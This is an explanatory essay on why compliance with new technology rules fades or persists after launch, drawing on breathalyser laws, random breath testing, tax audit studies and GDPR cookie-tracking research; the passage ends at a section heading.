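# Why compliance with new technology rules fades after launch and what sustains it

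## What compliance is and how its course over time is measured

Compliance means that the people and organisations a rule applies to obey it. Governments now write rules for websites, online platforms and artificial intelligence. Websites in the European Union must ask visitors before tracking them, employers in New York City must publish bias audits of some of the software they use to choose among job applicants, and the EU's AI Act requires AI providers to document their systems and manage the risks those systems pose. Most of these rules are only a few years old, and it is often unclear how many firms still follow them after they take effect.

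Dimova, Toubiana and colleagues found in *A history of GDPR cookie banner compliance* (2026) that cookie banners on European websites improved between 2018 and 2024. This well-measured case is evidence against the common hypothesis that compliance fades because firms make visible changes at launch and slip back when nobody seems to be checking.

*Compliance*, Parker and Nielsen's 2017 overview of the research, distinguishes two ways scholars of regulation use the word, which it calls objectivist and interpretivist. Objectivist research examines whether and why behaviour obeys an obligation, while interpretivist research examines how firms rework a rule's meaning as they put it into practice. Measuring change requires the objectivist sense, since two measurements are comparable only if the test stays fixed. Interpretivist work is still a useful warning that the accepted reading of a rule can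 change while its text stays the same.

### Terms

The *compliance rate* is the share of those subject to a rule who meet it at a given time, according to a stated test. If 300 of 1,000 online shops show a "reject all" button on 1 March, the rate on that test is 30%. The choice of test matters because a shop can show the button but keep tracking visitors who press it. A *compliance curve* plots the rate over the months or years after a rule takes effect. A researcher could draw one by repeating the check on the same shops every quarter for three years.

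*Formal compliance* means doing what the text of a rule requires, whether or not that serves the rule's purpose. For example, an AI company might publish a safety document that has every heading the law lists but nothing an outsider could check. *Substantive compliance* means achieving the rule's purpose, such as when a website actually stops tracking visitors who press "reject". Parker and Nielsen make the same distinction for pollution rules, where a firm may install the required technology whether or not pollution falls as a result.

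*Detectability* is how likely a violation is to be noticed, and by whom, given what outsiders can see. Anyone who opens a web page can spot a missing button, but a job applicant can rarely tell whether software ranked the application. *Enforcement capacity* is the staff, skills, legal powers and money a regulator has for finding and punishing violations. *Null Compliance* (2024), an early field study of New York's hiring-software law, points out that the law gives the city's regulator no power to look for violations, so enforcement depends on complaints.

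### The expected-penalty model

The usual starting point for explaining compliance is an economic model of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated law-breaking as an ordinary choice: a person offends if the expected utility of doing so exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Write *p* for the probability of conviction, *f* for the punishment expressed in money, *Y* for the income from the offence and *U* for the value the offender puts on income. The expected utility of offending is then

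*p* · *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *p*) · *U*(*Y*).

For a firm that cares only about money and values every euro equally, this reduces to *Y* − *pf*, where *Y* is the extra profit from violating the rule. The firm complies when the *expected penalty*, *pf*, is larger than *Y*.

A hypothetical website operator earns an extra €200,000 a year by tracking visitors who have refused. The fine is €2 million, and the regulator catches and fines one such operator in twenty each year. The expected annual penalty is therefore 5% of €2 million, or €100,000, so violating leaves the operator €100,000 better off on average. Violating loses money on average once the chance of a fine exceeds 10%. At 15%, the expected penalty is €300,000, so the operator complies.

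The same arithmetic gives a compliance rate. Suppose 100 operators would gain amounts spread evenly from nothing to €400,000 by violating a rule. About 25 of them comply if the expected penalty is €100,000, and about 75 if it is €300,000. The rate stays constant over time unless the gains, the fine or the chance of punishment changes, or firms change their beliefs about them. Those beliefs may matter more than the true odds. Parker and Nielsen note that heavy penalties have no effect on firms that do not know of them or that think they are unlikely to be caught.

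In theory, a regulator could also get the operator in the example to comply by keeping the odds at one in twenty and tripling the fine. For a firm indifferent to risk, the two approaches are equivalent. Becker reported a widespread view among people with judicial experience that certainty of conviction deters more than severity, which in his framework implies that offenders like risk. He also saw that governments might choose severity anyway, because raising the odds takes police, judges and courts, while raising the punishment looks almost free. This creates steady political pressure to spend little on detection and punish hard. But he mentions that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment seems excessive. For technology rules, a maximum fine, such as the 4% of worldwide turnover in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), is therefore a poor guide to the expected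 penalty unless one also knows how often the regulator imposes fines and how large they are.

The simple version of the model, which just multiplies the chance of a fine by its size, leaves out a good deal. Becker included a catch-all variable for other influences, such as a person's willingness to break the law. Reputation matters because firms want the approval of customers, investors and trading partners, and a sanction can hurt them more by damaging that approval than by taking their money. Habit matters too. Once a trade has built a duty into its standard practice, most people in it comply without thinking about the rule.

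Compliance also depends on whether people believe in the rule. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) argues that people who experience a duty as box-ticking will treat it that way. It describes a workshop in which software practitioners sorted legal requirements by impact and effort. They rated duties that help users or developers, such as disclosing that a user is dealing with an AI, as high-impact, and duties that mainly help auditors, such as technical documentation, as low-impact despite the considerable work involved. One workshop is weak evidence, but the pattern would be a problem for transparency rules, because the main readers of the documents they require are often auditors and regulators.

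A firm that has never heard of a duty cannot weigh the penalty for breaching it. Parker and Nielsen observe that firms often discover their obligations only when they see a regulator act against a competitor. Enforcement may therefore raise compliance by informing firms of their duties as well as by deterring them. A 2000 report by the OECD, an intergovernmental policy organisation, sorted the causes of non-compliance into lack of knowledge, lack of willingness and lack of ability. The expected-penalty model covers only the financial part of willingness.

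The model also treats the chance of detection as fixed, but regulated firms can often influence it. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) analyses a game in which an AI vendor decides how open its system is to inspection and how much to spend on reducing harm. A customer then decides how closely to monitor the system, knowing that switching suppliers would be costly. Penalties require evidence, and the vendor controls part of it. The vendor's best move is to be exactly as open as procurement rules require.

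In Burnat and Davidson's worked example, the probability of harm starts at 0.60, and the socially best outcome is to reduce it to zero. With costly switching and no independent audit, the vendor reduces it only to 0.37. Cheaper switching lowers it to 0.27, and adding a strong independent audit lowers it to zero. The vendor meets the visible requirement in all three settings, so a survey of paperwork would record full compliance each time. Burnat and Davidson call the first two outcomes "proxy compliance". The numbers are illustrative, but they show how formal and substantive compliance could differ indefinitely, even when every party acts sensibly from its own point of view.

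### Shapes of the curve

Four patterns of compliance over time are worth distinguishing. In the first, a surge followed by a decline, the compliance rate jumps around the start date and later falls. *Weak Enforcement and Low Compliance in PCI DSS* (Park and Hastings, 2025) cites an industry report in which the share of organisations fully complying with the payment-card industry's data security standard fell from 43.4% in 2020 to 14.3% in 2023. This resembles the decline in the first pattern, but Park and Hastings regard the sharp drop in 2023 as temporary because organisations were preparing for a new version of the standard. The drop is therefore a poor test of whether compliance declines on its own.

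In a slow rise, compliance starts low and climbs for years. Dimova and colleagues tracked a fixed set of sites and found that the share with a reject button rose from 3% in 2018 to 31% in 2024. In a plateau, compliance levels off well short of 100%. Among sites using banners from OneTrust, a large supplier of consent software, the share with a reject button was 47% at the end of 2022 and 49% in 2024. Finally, compliance can be low from the start. Five months after New York's hiring-software law took effect, *Null Compliance* found bias audits on the websites of 18 of 391 employers and the required notices to applicants on 13.

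The measured trend depends heavily on when measurement starts. The OneTrust figure had been 33% in March 2021, so a study that began then would show a rise, while one that began in December 2022 would show a plateau. If the first count comes in month five, researchers cannot tell whether firms ignored the rule from the start or many obeyed it for six weeks and then stopped. To show a decline, a researcher needs at least two measurements by the same test on comparable firms, with the first early enough to catch the peak. An average can also mislead, because it can stay flat when half the firms slip and the other half improve.

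### Why a curve might fall

If compliance does decline in a given case, there are at least six candidate causes.

- The regulated learn from experience that detection is rare, and the penalty they expect shrinks accordingly.
- Attention and staff move on, so that nobody inside the firm is left to keep the duty going.
- Product updates break what worked, for instance when a redesign drops a label or a button that the old version had.
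- Firms learn to satisfy only the letter of the rule, and its purpose goes unserved behind correct paperwork.
- Newcomers never comply, and they pull down the overall rate even if every older firm holds steady.
- Lawmakers or regulators soften the rule, and firms stop doing what it no longer demands.

These causes affect the measurements differently. If newcomers are the cause, the compliance rate falls across the whole market but holds among the firms that were there at the start. If firms have begun to follow only the letter of the rule, compliance falls on a substantive test but not on a formal one. Broken updates should cause scattered failures soon after new releases, often at firms that did not intend to break any rules. Softening is harder to detect, because the compliance rate may rise when a rule becomes easier to meet, even as behaviour gets worse.

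There is little direct evidence that staff and attention are lost over time. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026), a review of 161 empirical studies, reports that responsible AI teams inside companies are severely understaffed and that some of their posts lack job security. This makes such a loss plausible, but it is evidence of a chronic shortage rather than a decline. The review calls for more studies that follow teams over long periods to see whether their practices last.

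### Measurement traps

The most basic problem in measuring compliance is not knowing how many firms a rule binds. New York's law covers hiring software only if the employer gives its output decisive weight, and employers judge that for themselves. A missing audit report may mean that the employer uses no such software, considers its software out of scope, or did the audit and kept the result private. *Null Compliance* takes its title from this problem, because researchers can count confirmed compliance but cannot establish non-compliance. Its 5% figure comes from finding 18 audit reports among the 391 employers the investigators checked. If only 40 of those employers had been using software within the law's scope, the rate would be 45%.

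Environmental regulators faced this problem much earlier. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) Office of Inspector General's *Limited Knowledge of the Universe of Regulated Entities* (2005) examined six of the agency's programme areas and concluded that the EPA could not determine overall compliance levels in five. The agency was still using a 2001 table of some 41 million regulated entities, although the number in the six areas had grown by 35% in four years. The report adds that firms may be less likely to comply if they realise the regulator does not know about them. If so, a rate computed from the regulator's own list will tend to be too high. Regulators can avoid this bias by checking nearly everyone or a random sample. An older EPA study found that state agencies produced statistically valid rates only where they inspected at least 80% of the regulated population, and EPA (2007)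 described other programmes that used random inspections to publish such rates.

A second problem arises when the sample or test changes between dates. Dimova and colleagues detected cookie banners on 36% of archived web pages in September 2024. An earlier team had run the same detection tool on live websites and found banners on 57%. Joining those two results into one curve would show a drop of 21 percentage points that never happened. Following a fixed set of sites through the same archives avoids this problem but misses new sites. The payment-card figures have a related problem because the standard itself was about to change.

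Enforcement actions are also a poor measure of compliance. Lacking a direct measure for the GDPR, Park and Hastings divided the 493 penalty cases of 2022 by the EU's 36.7 million organisations, multiplied by 10,000 and subtracted the result from one, which gave an "implementation rate" of 87%. The multiplier is arbitrary, and using 1,000 would give a rate of 99%, while 100,000 would give one below zero. By the same method, compliance with HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, rose from about 92% in 2022 to about 95% in 2023 solely because penalty cases fell from 22 to 13, and it would reach 100% if the regulator stopped issuing fines. Park and Hastings also cite more direct survey evidence that suggests much lower compliance with the GDPR, with 42% of organisations able to answer a request for personal data within the legal deadline in 2019.

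The OECD's toolkit for inspectorates advises against judging an agency by how many inspections it makes or violations it finds, because an agency judged this way scores better when compliance is poor. It recommends measuring outcomes such as safety and health, and treating improved compliance as an intermediate step towards them. Counts of fines can help estimate the chance of punishment, but only alongside a separate estimate of how many firms were breaking the rule.

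## Drink-driving laws and tax audits: how long the effect of enforcement lasts

Few technology rules have compliance data from before they took effect. Drink-driving laws and tax audits have something close to it, because governments were already counting road casualties and storing tax returns for other purposes. Researchers have used these records to measure how behaviour changes when enforcement starts and how long the change lasts.

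### Britain's breathalyser law

Britain's Road Safety Act 1967 is the classic case of a law whose effect faded. The Act made it an offence to drive with more than 80 milligrams of alcohol in 100 millilitres of blood. Police could demand a breath test from any driver who had an accident, committed a moving traffic offence or gave them reason to suspect drinking. The punishment drivers feared most, losing their licence for a year, had been in force since 1962. The Act therefore changed the chance of conviction, or at least what drivers believed it to be, but not the severity of the punishment.

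The American sociologist H. Laurence Ross and two colleagues first examined the Act in *Determining the social effects of a legal reform* (Ross, Campbell and Glass, 1970). They used an interrupted time series, which tests whether the level or trend of regular counts changes at the date of a reform. To rule out other causes, Ross compared hours when many drivers have been drinking with hours when few have. In *Deterrence of the Drinking Driver* (1981), he reported that deaths and serious injuries on weekend nights fell by 66% from September to October 1967, when the Act took effect. The fall during weekday commuting hours was small enough to be due to chance.

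Most of the gain was lost within five years. The share of road deaths that occurred between 10 p.m. and 4 a.m. fell from 28.3% in the year before the Act to 21.3% in its first year, then rose to 26.2% by 1972–73, reversing about 70% of the improvement. Among drivers killed in crashes, the share whose blood tests were over the limit fell from 32% in the months before the Act to 20% in 1968, then rose to 38% in 1976.

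Ross's explanation is that drivers at first greatly overestimated their chance of being tested. The government spent £350,000 on publicity, and court cases over loopholes then kept the Act in the news. Yet in 1970 the police gave only about 70,000 breath tests in a country of 58 million people, roughly one for every two million vehicle miles. Drivers gradually learned that they could drive home from the pub without meeting any police.

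Ross had no direct evidence of what drivers believed. Learning cannot explain all of the later rise in drink-driving, because it should return drink-driving to roughly its old level, and blood tests show it rose above that. British officials pointed to rising alcohol consumption. Ross replied that drink-driving had first fallen without any drop in alcohol sales, because people had separated their drinking from their driving. This shows that drinking and drink-driving can change independently, but not that they did so in the 1970s.

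Events in Cheshire in 1975 support his account. For one week in July, police there tested every driver they dealt with at night after a crash or traffic offence. They gave 284 tests, against 31 in the same period a year earlier, but did not publicise the effort, and serious crashes did not fall. They did the same for most of September. This time the news got out, motoring organisations protested, and serious crashes fell significantly. The July effort was much shorter, so the comparison is loose, but it fits the idea that drivers respond to the enforcement they have heard about.

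Drink-driving deaths eventually fell a long way, though compliance data ending in 1976 would not have shown it. About Manchester (2017), a local news site, reported 1,640 alcohol-related road deaths in 1967 and about 200 a year by 2015, despite a large increase in car ownership.

### A worked example of learning

The static expected-penalty model can produce a decline if the chance of punishment that people believe in replaces the true one. Let *p* be the true chance, *b*₀ the believed chance at launch and *λ* the share of the remaining error that people correct each year. After *t* years the believed chance is

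*b*ₜ = *p* + (*b*₀ − *p*)(1 − *λ*)ᵗ.

The 100 hypothetical website operators from the previous section have the same spread of gains and face the same €2 million fine, with a true chance of 5% a year. Publicity at launch leads them to believe the chance is 13%, and each year they correct half of the remaining error.

| Years after launch | Believed chance of a fine | Expected penalty | Operators complying |
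|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13% | €260,000 | 65 |
| 1 | 9% | €180,000 | 45 |
| 2 | 7% | €140,000 | 35 |
| 3 | 6% | €120,000 | 30 |

Compliance falls towards 25 operators, the number who would comply if they knew the true chance, even though the rule, the fine and the regulator's work have not changed. The regulator could keep it at 65 by raising the true chance to 13%. Suppose instead that a short campaign in year three raises the believed chance back to 9% and then stops. Compliance rises to 45 and is still 35 a year later, compared with 27 or 28 without the campaign. The difference is *residual deterrence*, the part of an enforcement effect that lasts after enforcement has stopped.

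Learning can also raise compliance. If the operators had initially believed the chance was 1%, only 5 would have complied at launch, then 15 a year later and 20 the year after. Firms that ignore a rule at first could therefore start to comply as news of real fines spreads.

### Random breath testing in New South Wales

Ross's survey covered several countries and found no drink-driving law whose deterrent effect had clearly become permanent. The Australian criminologist Ross Homel and others concluded that police needed to test far more drivers, in a way that no driver could expect to avoid. New South Wales adopted random breath testing in December 1982, which let police stop any driver at any time. Homel, McKay and Henstridge report in *The Impact on Accidents of Random Breath Testing in New South Wales* that police carried out about a million tests in the first year among three million licensed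 drivers, with heavy advertising. In Britain in 1970, police carried out about one test for every 830 inhabitants.

Homel and his co-authors analysed daily accident counts from 1976 to 1992, controlling for rain, holidays, the economy and other influences. Their model allowed for both an effect that decays and a permanent one. How long the effect lasted depended on the type of accident. Fatal accidents fell by 48% at first, but that drop had almost disappeared after four and a half months. Single-vehicle night-time accidents, a better proxy for drink-driving, fell by 24%, and the reduction lasted nearly five years. Daytime collisions on school days, which rarely involve alcohol, hardly changed.

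The amount of testing mattered as well. Homel and colleagues estimated that each extra 1,000 drivers tested per day was associated with 12% fewer single-vehicle night-time accidents, and that the effect of a given level of testing lasted about 15 months on average. They later estimated that the overall reduction in these accidents had shrunk to 3% by 1989 but recovered to 22% by 1992, after police increased testing.

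Span and Stanislaw found a steadier effect in *Evaluation of the Long Term Impact of a Deterrence-Based Random Breath Testing*. They compared the number of drivers who crashed during drinking hours with the number who crashed at other times. The ratio fell by 26% for men and 21% for women and stayed down for ten years, with no sign that the extra tests of the late 1980s reduced it further. The two analyses differ on whether the effect dipped and how much additional testing helped, but in both the effect was above 20% in 1992.

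Testing may not explain the whole effect. In testimony to the Canadian Parliament, published on openparliament.ca, a witness said that Australian states introduced mandatory loss of licence at about the same time, which makes the effects hard to separate. But a stricter law alone can achieve very little. Scotland lowered its alcohol limit in 2014, and Francesconi and James (2021), in *None for the Road*, found no effect on drink-driving or collisions. They named weak enforcement and the lack of cheap alternative transport as the likely reasons.

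### Crackdowns and residual deterrence

Few authorities can check a third of the people they regulate every year, so many rely on short bursts of enforcement. In 1990 the American criminologist Lawrence Sherman reviewed 18 case studies of police crackdowns, which are sudden increases in police presence, sanctions or threats of arrest aimed at a particular offence or place. Fifteen showed an initial deterrent effect. In most of the longer crackdowns this effect began to shrink after a short time, sometimes while the extra police were still there, which Sherman called initial decay. But five studies that kept collecting data after the crackdown ended found that deterrence continued well beyond that point, and in two of them it continued for longer than the crackdown had lasted.

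If deterrence fades during a crackdown but lasts for a while after it ends, the last weeks of a long crackdown achieve little. Sherman therefore proposed that police leave earlier, move to another target and return at unpredictable times, so that deterrence persists in several places at once. The same reasoning would apply to Chinese regulators' enforcement campaigns, provided that firms cannot predict the next one.

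In an experiment in Rajasthan, India, police either kept their sobriety checkpoints at the best location or rotated them among three. The experiment covered 183 police stations, according to *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*, a summary by J-PAL, a research centre that runs policy trials. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* (Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues, 2019) found that rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect. These reductions cover a two-month crackdown and the six weeks after it, according to the trial's registry entry (Banerjee, 2017). Drivers learned about the checkpoints and adjusted to them, so the researchers calculated that half the checks should take place on roads that had less drink-driving to begin with.

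That result is good evidence for unpredictable locations, but weaker evidence of how long police can stay away. Barnes, Williams and colleagues, including Sherman, studied the timing directly in *Sweet Spots of Residual Deterrence*. Each day for 248 days, they randomly chose which of 15 crime hot spots would receive targeted patrols, and they concluded that police could stay away for four days after the last patrol. That is far shorter than the 15 months estimated for breath tests in New South Wales. One plausible reason is that people at a hot spot can see that the police have gone, whereas drivers can't see whether a checkpoint is ahead.

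### What taxpayers declare after an audit

Accident counts cover a whole population, but tax records let researchers follow the individuals who were audited. Between the tax years 1998/99 and 2008/09, the UK tax authority, HMRC, randomly selected about 53,400 people who file their own returns and audited about 35,600 of them. More than a third of those audited had underpaid. *The Dynamic Effects of Tax Audits* (Advani, Elming and Shaw, 2019) compared the people selected with others who were eligible but not selected.

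Audited taxpayers reported more tax than the comparison group for at least five years, but the difference was close to zero by the eighth year. The average audit recovered £826 directly and led to another £1,230 over the following five years. In the published version, Advani, Elming and Shaw (2023) attribute 60–65% of the revenue from audits to changes in what taxpayers reported afterwards. These figures measure what people declared, and HMRC re-audited too few of them to show how honest their later returns were.

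Advani and colleagues compared three explanations for the pattern. If an audit made people expect a larger penalty, its effect should be permanent. If it made them think detection more likely, the effect should fade at the same speed for every kind of income. The tax authority also learns from an audit what a person really earns, which makes later underreporting easier to spot. If this explained the pattern, the effect should last longest for stable income such as a pension, because a figure from three years ago is a much better guide to a person's current pension than to a sole trader's current profit.

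The evidence favours the information explanation. The effect on reported pension income was still about 80% of its peak six years later, while the effects on self-employment income and dividends were close to zero after three years. The estimates for separate kinds of income are imprecise, so the researchers also compared pairs of income sources held by the same people. The effect faded faster for the less stable source in eight of ten comparisons, which would happen by chance about 5.5% of the time. Only people whose returns contained errors changed their reporting, which also fits the information explanation, because an audit that finds nothing wrong gives HMRC little new information.

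American data show a similar split. *Once Bitten, Twice Shy* (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2015) used four waves of about 15,000 random audits each, covering the tax years 2006 to 2009. After an audit, reported taxable income rose by about $1,200 within two years and stayed there for at least six. Sole traders' reported business income rose by more than $1,000 in the first two years, but the effect was statistically insignificant by the fourth year and negative in the fifth and sixth. The published version (DeBacker, Heim and colleagues, 2018) concludes that the effect is short-lived where no third party, such as an employer, reports the income to the tax authority, and that people with volatile incomes soon return to their old behaviour.

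DeBacker and colleagues describe two ways an audit might change taxpayers' beliefs. Taxpayers might raise their estimate of the risk of an audit, then lower it each year that no auditor comes, as Ross thought drivers did. Or they might assume that another audit is unlikely soon, and so cheat more straight away. Some laboratory experiments have found the second reaction, known as the bomb-crater effect after soldiers who sheltered in fresh craters because they thought a second shell was unlikely to land there. Neither the British nor the American data show this effect for individual taxpayers overall.

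Advani and colleagues point out that the American authorities tell people that their audit is random, while HMRC does not. American taxpayers therefore have less reason to take an audit as a sign of suspicion, yet the later gain relative to the money first recovered was about the same in both countries. This also suggests that fear of another audit is not the main cause of that gain.

### From drivers and taxpayers to companies

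Companies do seem to show the bomb-crater effect. DeBacker, Heim and colleagues (2015), in *Legal Enforcement and Corporate Behavior*, found that American corporations became gradually more aggressive in reducing their tax for a few years after an audit, then sharply less so. This is consistent with firms expecting a period without audits and then another audit. In Chile, *Firms Response to Tax Enforcement through Audits* found that audits raised the sales and taxable income firms reported, mostly among very small firms and for no more than a year. These audits were not random, so the estimate is less reliable.

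News of enforcement also travels between firms. *Heard it Through the Grapevine* (Boning, Guyton and colleagues, 2018) reports a large American field experiment in which firms visited by tax officers paid substantially more tax. Other clients of the same tax preparers paid slightly more too, while subsidiaries of the visited firms paid slightly less. Letters had a much smaller direct effect and no effect on connected firms, but they may still be worthwhile because they are cheap. Beer, Erard and colleagues (2025) put the average cost of a US tax audit at $6,418 face to face and $564 by correspondence.

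The information explanation probably also applies to software. A regulator learns from an inspection how a product works on one date, and that knowledge becomes less useful as the product changes. It should stay useful longer if the firm rarely updates the product than if it rebuilds it every few months. The tax studies do not test this idea, but it is a reason for regulators to schedule repeat audits according to how fast a product changes.

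Ross's account of drivers applies less well to technology rules, because it depends on people badly overestimating their chance of being caught when a rule takes effect. A large company's lawyers can look up how many fines a regulator has issued, so the company may never make that mistake, and its compliance may start low instead of surging and fading. Small firms without lawyers are more like Ross's drivers. Violations are also harder to detect. A roadside test takes minutes and produces a number, but a regulator checking whether hiring software discriminates needs data that the employer or vendor holds. Increasing the number of inspections may therefore achieve less than it did in New South Wales.

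A driver also decides anew each night whether to drive after drinking, while a company can often comply by building something once. Undoing that work costs money and may attract attention, so a company can keep complying after it stops fearing enforcement. Recurring duties, such as a yearly audit or a label on each new piece of content, are more like the driver's decision, because the company can stop at any point by skipping the next one.

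## Cookie consent and tracking in Europe after the GDPR

A website can build a cookie banner once and leave it alone, but it makes a new decision each time it adds a tracking tool. Websites cut back on tracking within days of the GDPR taking effect on 25 May 2018, but had reversed much of the cut by the end of the year. Their banners, by contrast, were poor at first and improved over six years.

A cookie is a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Some cookies keep a visitor logged in or remember what is in a shopping basket, while others carry an identifier that lets a company recognise the same browser later. A third-party tracker is code from an outside company, such as Google Analytics, that can collect data about a site's visitors. A company whose code runs on thousands of sites can follow one person across all of them.

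### What the law requires of a banner

Two EU laws govern cookie consent. The ePrivacy Directive, as revised in 2009, requires a site to get consent before it stores or reads cookies on someone's device, unless the service needs them to work. The GDPR defines consent and governs the use of personal data, which include cookie identifiers. Consent must be freely given, for stated purposes and through a clear action, and it must be as easy to withdraw as to give. Most site owners chose to ask for it through banners, which neither law mentions.

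A lawful banner has to appear before any tracking starts, explain who wants the data and why, and let the visitor refuse. Regulators disagree about how refusal must work. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, holds that refusing must be as easy as accepting, so a banner with an "accept" button needs a "reject" button beside it. A taskforce of the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national authorities together, took a similar view. But Dimova and colleagues quote Italian guidelines from 2021 under which a visitor's first action on a site may be used only to give consent, not to refuse it. Most banner research tests for a reject button, which is a stricter standard than the official reading in at least one large country.

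National authorities enforce both the GDPR and the ePrivacy Directive. In cross-border GDPR cases, the lead authority is the one in the country where the company has its main European base, which is Ireland for Google and Facebook. The ePrivacy Directive has no such rule, so the French authority, the CNIL, could act against both companies itself.

In 2018 the GDPR raised the maximum fine to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Earlier maximums ranged from €12,000 to €600,000, depending on the country, according to *European Privacy Law and Global Markets for Data* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2020). But *Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) cites a survey in which 21 of 30 authorities said they lacked the staff, money or technology they needed. It adds that regulators imposed no precedent-setting fines in this field until December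 2020, when France's CNIL fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over their cookies. Until then the expected penalty was probably small for most sites, though their owners could not have known that in advance.

### Tracking before and after May 2018

Johnson and colleagues made the most detailed record of the GDPR's first months. They combined lists of the 2,000 most popular sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world, which gave them 27,303 usable sites. They visited each homepage up to 14 times between 23 May and early December 2018, using software that connected from France and did not click on anything. Just before the GDPR took effect, the average site contacted 14.5 outside companies. A week later it contacted 12.4, a fall of 15%, and three-quarters of that fall came within a few days. By the end of the year the average had returned to its old level.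 Advertising companies, which regulators had criticised most, became 24% less common at first and were still 6% less common at the end of the year.

The rebound resembles the British breathalyser curve, with no fines to sustain the early change. Johnson and colleagues suggest that the lack of enforcement may have contributed to the rebound, but they could not observe what site owners expected. They also tested other explanations. Sites' use of outside companies had been growing by about 6% a year before the GDPR, and continued growth at that rate would explain about a fifth of the rebound. Sites that installed a consent tool and then added more trackers would explain only 1.4% of it.

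By December, site owners had restored only a third of the tracker connections they had cut in the first week. Most of the rebound came from connections to companies that the sites had not used before.

Johnson and colleagues also found that sites with a small share of European visitors cut about twice as many outside companies as sites with a large share, which fits the expected-penalty model. They suspect this is because the maximum fine depends on worldwide revenue. A site that earned little from Europeans risked as large a fine as one that earned nearly everything from them, but it gave up less by reducing how much it tracked them.

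Peukert and colleagues had a longer record from before the change. They followed 110,706 sites from May 2017 to November 2018 through HTTP Archive, a public project that regularly records how web pages load. The number of outside domains that sites contacted fell by 8.1% on sites with EU addresses and 2.4% on others, then began to rise again. Their model predicts that the EU sites would return to their starting level after 22 months, but their data cover only the first six. Third-party cookies fell further, by 12.8% on EU sites, and kept declining.

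Part of that decline may reflect a change in tracking methods. Apple began blocking third-party tracking cookies in 2017, and Google, Microsoft and Facebook responded by setting cookies through the domain of the site a person was visiting. These count as first-party cookies, which became slightly more common after the GDPR. Researchers who count only third-party cookies will miss this tracking.

Hu and Sastry (2019), in *Characterising Third Party Cookie Usage in the EU after GDPR*, compared the 100 most popular sites in the UK one week before and one week after the GDPR took effect. The average number of third-party cookies fell by more than 10%. They also collected weekly browsing records from nine people in the UK for a year. Cookie numbers in those browsers dipped around May 2018 but were about the same in January 2019 as a year earlier. Hu and Sastry think the volunteers mostly accepted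 the default settings. With only nine people, a few changes in browsing habits could have hidden a real decline.

The study with the longest follow-up is *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) on Online Tracking* (Miller, Lukic and Skiera, 2024). It compared 294 EU and non-EU publishers from May 2017 to December 2019, using data that the WhoTracks.me project gathered from real users' browsers. The average number of trackers rose in both groups, from 16.6 to 22.8 on EU sites and from 9.3 to 19.4 on non-EU sites. If EU sites had added as many trackers as non-EU sites without the GDPR, they would have reached an average of 26.7. On that assumption, the GDPR reduced tracking by about four trackers per site, or 14.8%.

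The estimate depends on the assumption that, without the GDPR, tracker counts on EU sites would have grown by the same number as on the other sites. If they had grown by the same percentage instead, EU sites would have reached 34.7 trackers, and the reduction would be about a third. But in a wider sample of 29,735 publishers, Miller and colleagues found a reduction of only about one tracker per site.

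| Study | Sample | How it observed tracking | Early change | Later course |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues | 27,303 sites | Software with a French connection, no clicks | 15% fewer outside companies | Back to the old level within about six months |
| Peukert and colleagues | 110,706 sites | Archived visits from California | 8.1% fewer outside domains on EU sites | Growth resumed |
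| Hu and Sastry | 100 UK sites and nine UK users | Visits accepting default settings, and users' own browsing | Over 10% fewer third-party cookies | No lasting change for the nine users |
| Miller and colleagues | 294 publishers | Reports from real users' browsers | Small dip on EU sites | Growth on EU sites, but 14.8% below the estimate without the GDPR |

Much of the disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Johnson and colleagues compared tracking on each site with its level in May 2018, while Miller and colleagues compared tracking on EU sites with an estimate of what it would have been without the law. Both results can be true, because tracking in 2019 could be higher than before the GDPR and still lower than it would have been without it.

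Measurements of tracking also depend on how and from where a site is visited. Software that clicks on nothing records what a site does before anyone consents, while a real user's browser also records what happens after the user presses "accept". Software running in California may receive the version of a page meant for Americans.

Estimates from the same data source can differ depending on the sample and starting date. *The Impact of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Lukic, Miller and Skiera, 2021), an earlier version of the WhoTracks.me study, used 718 sites from April 2018 onwards and estimated a reduction of 8% to 9%. Lukic and colleagues also reviewed six earlier studies, all based on automated visits. Three found a short-term fall followed by a rise, two found no significant change, and one found a fall that its authors did not attribute to the GDPR.

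These counts do not measure compliance, which depends on whether a site got consent for the trackers that needed it, not on how many it used. But the software that Johnson and colleagues used never gave consent, and a week after the GDPR took effect, the average site it visited still contacted 12.4 outside companies. Some of these companies supplied fonts or hosted content and may not have needed consent. Others did, and the Irish and Dutch authorities reported that tracking before consent was still widespread in 2019.

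When Johnson and colleagues resumed regular scans in January 2020, they recorded another general decline in tracking, which lasted until mid-2021. The number of outside companies fell by 7% between August and October 2020, when the advertising industry introduced a new technical standard for passing on visitors' consent choices. It fell by another 3.6% in the four weeks around 1 April 2021, when the CNIL had said it would start enforcing its cookie rules. By then the average site contacted about 12 outside companies, fewer than in May 2018. *Did EU Data Laws Really Rein in Online Tracking?* (Miller, 2025) describes a similar response in 2019, when trackers became less common after a €50 million fine on Google but then rebounded.

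### What happens when a visitor refuses

Hu and Sastry tested compliance more directly by rejecting tracking by hand on popular British sites and checking whether it stopped. Some sites still set tracking cookies after the opt-out, and these sites had more third-party cookies than the average site that offered a choice.

Bouhoula, Kubicek and colleagues automated the test in *Automated Large-Scale Analysis of Cookie Notice Compliance* (2024). Their software finds a site's banner, works through its settings, refuses consent and classifies the cookies that the site sets anyway. They ran it on about 97,000 sites popular in the EU. Of the sites that offered a way to refuse, 65.4% probably went on collecting data after a refusal. The result is only probable because the software infers each cookie's purpose and is sometimes wrong.

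We cannot tell from a single measurement whether sites honour refusals more often than they did in 2018. The result does fit what we would expect, given that some violations are easier to detect than others. Any visitor can see that a banner has no reject button, but finding out that a site ignores the button takes technical skill or special software. A site owner who wants to keep tracking people therefore takes less risk by adding a button that does nothing than by leaving it out.

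### Six years of banners

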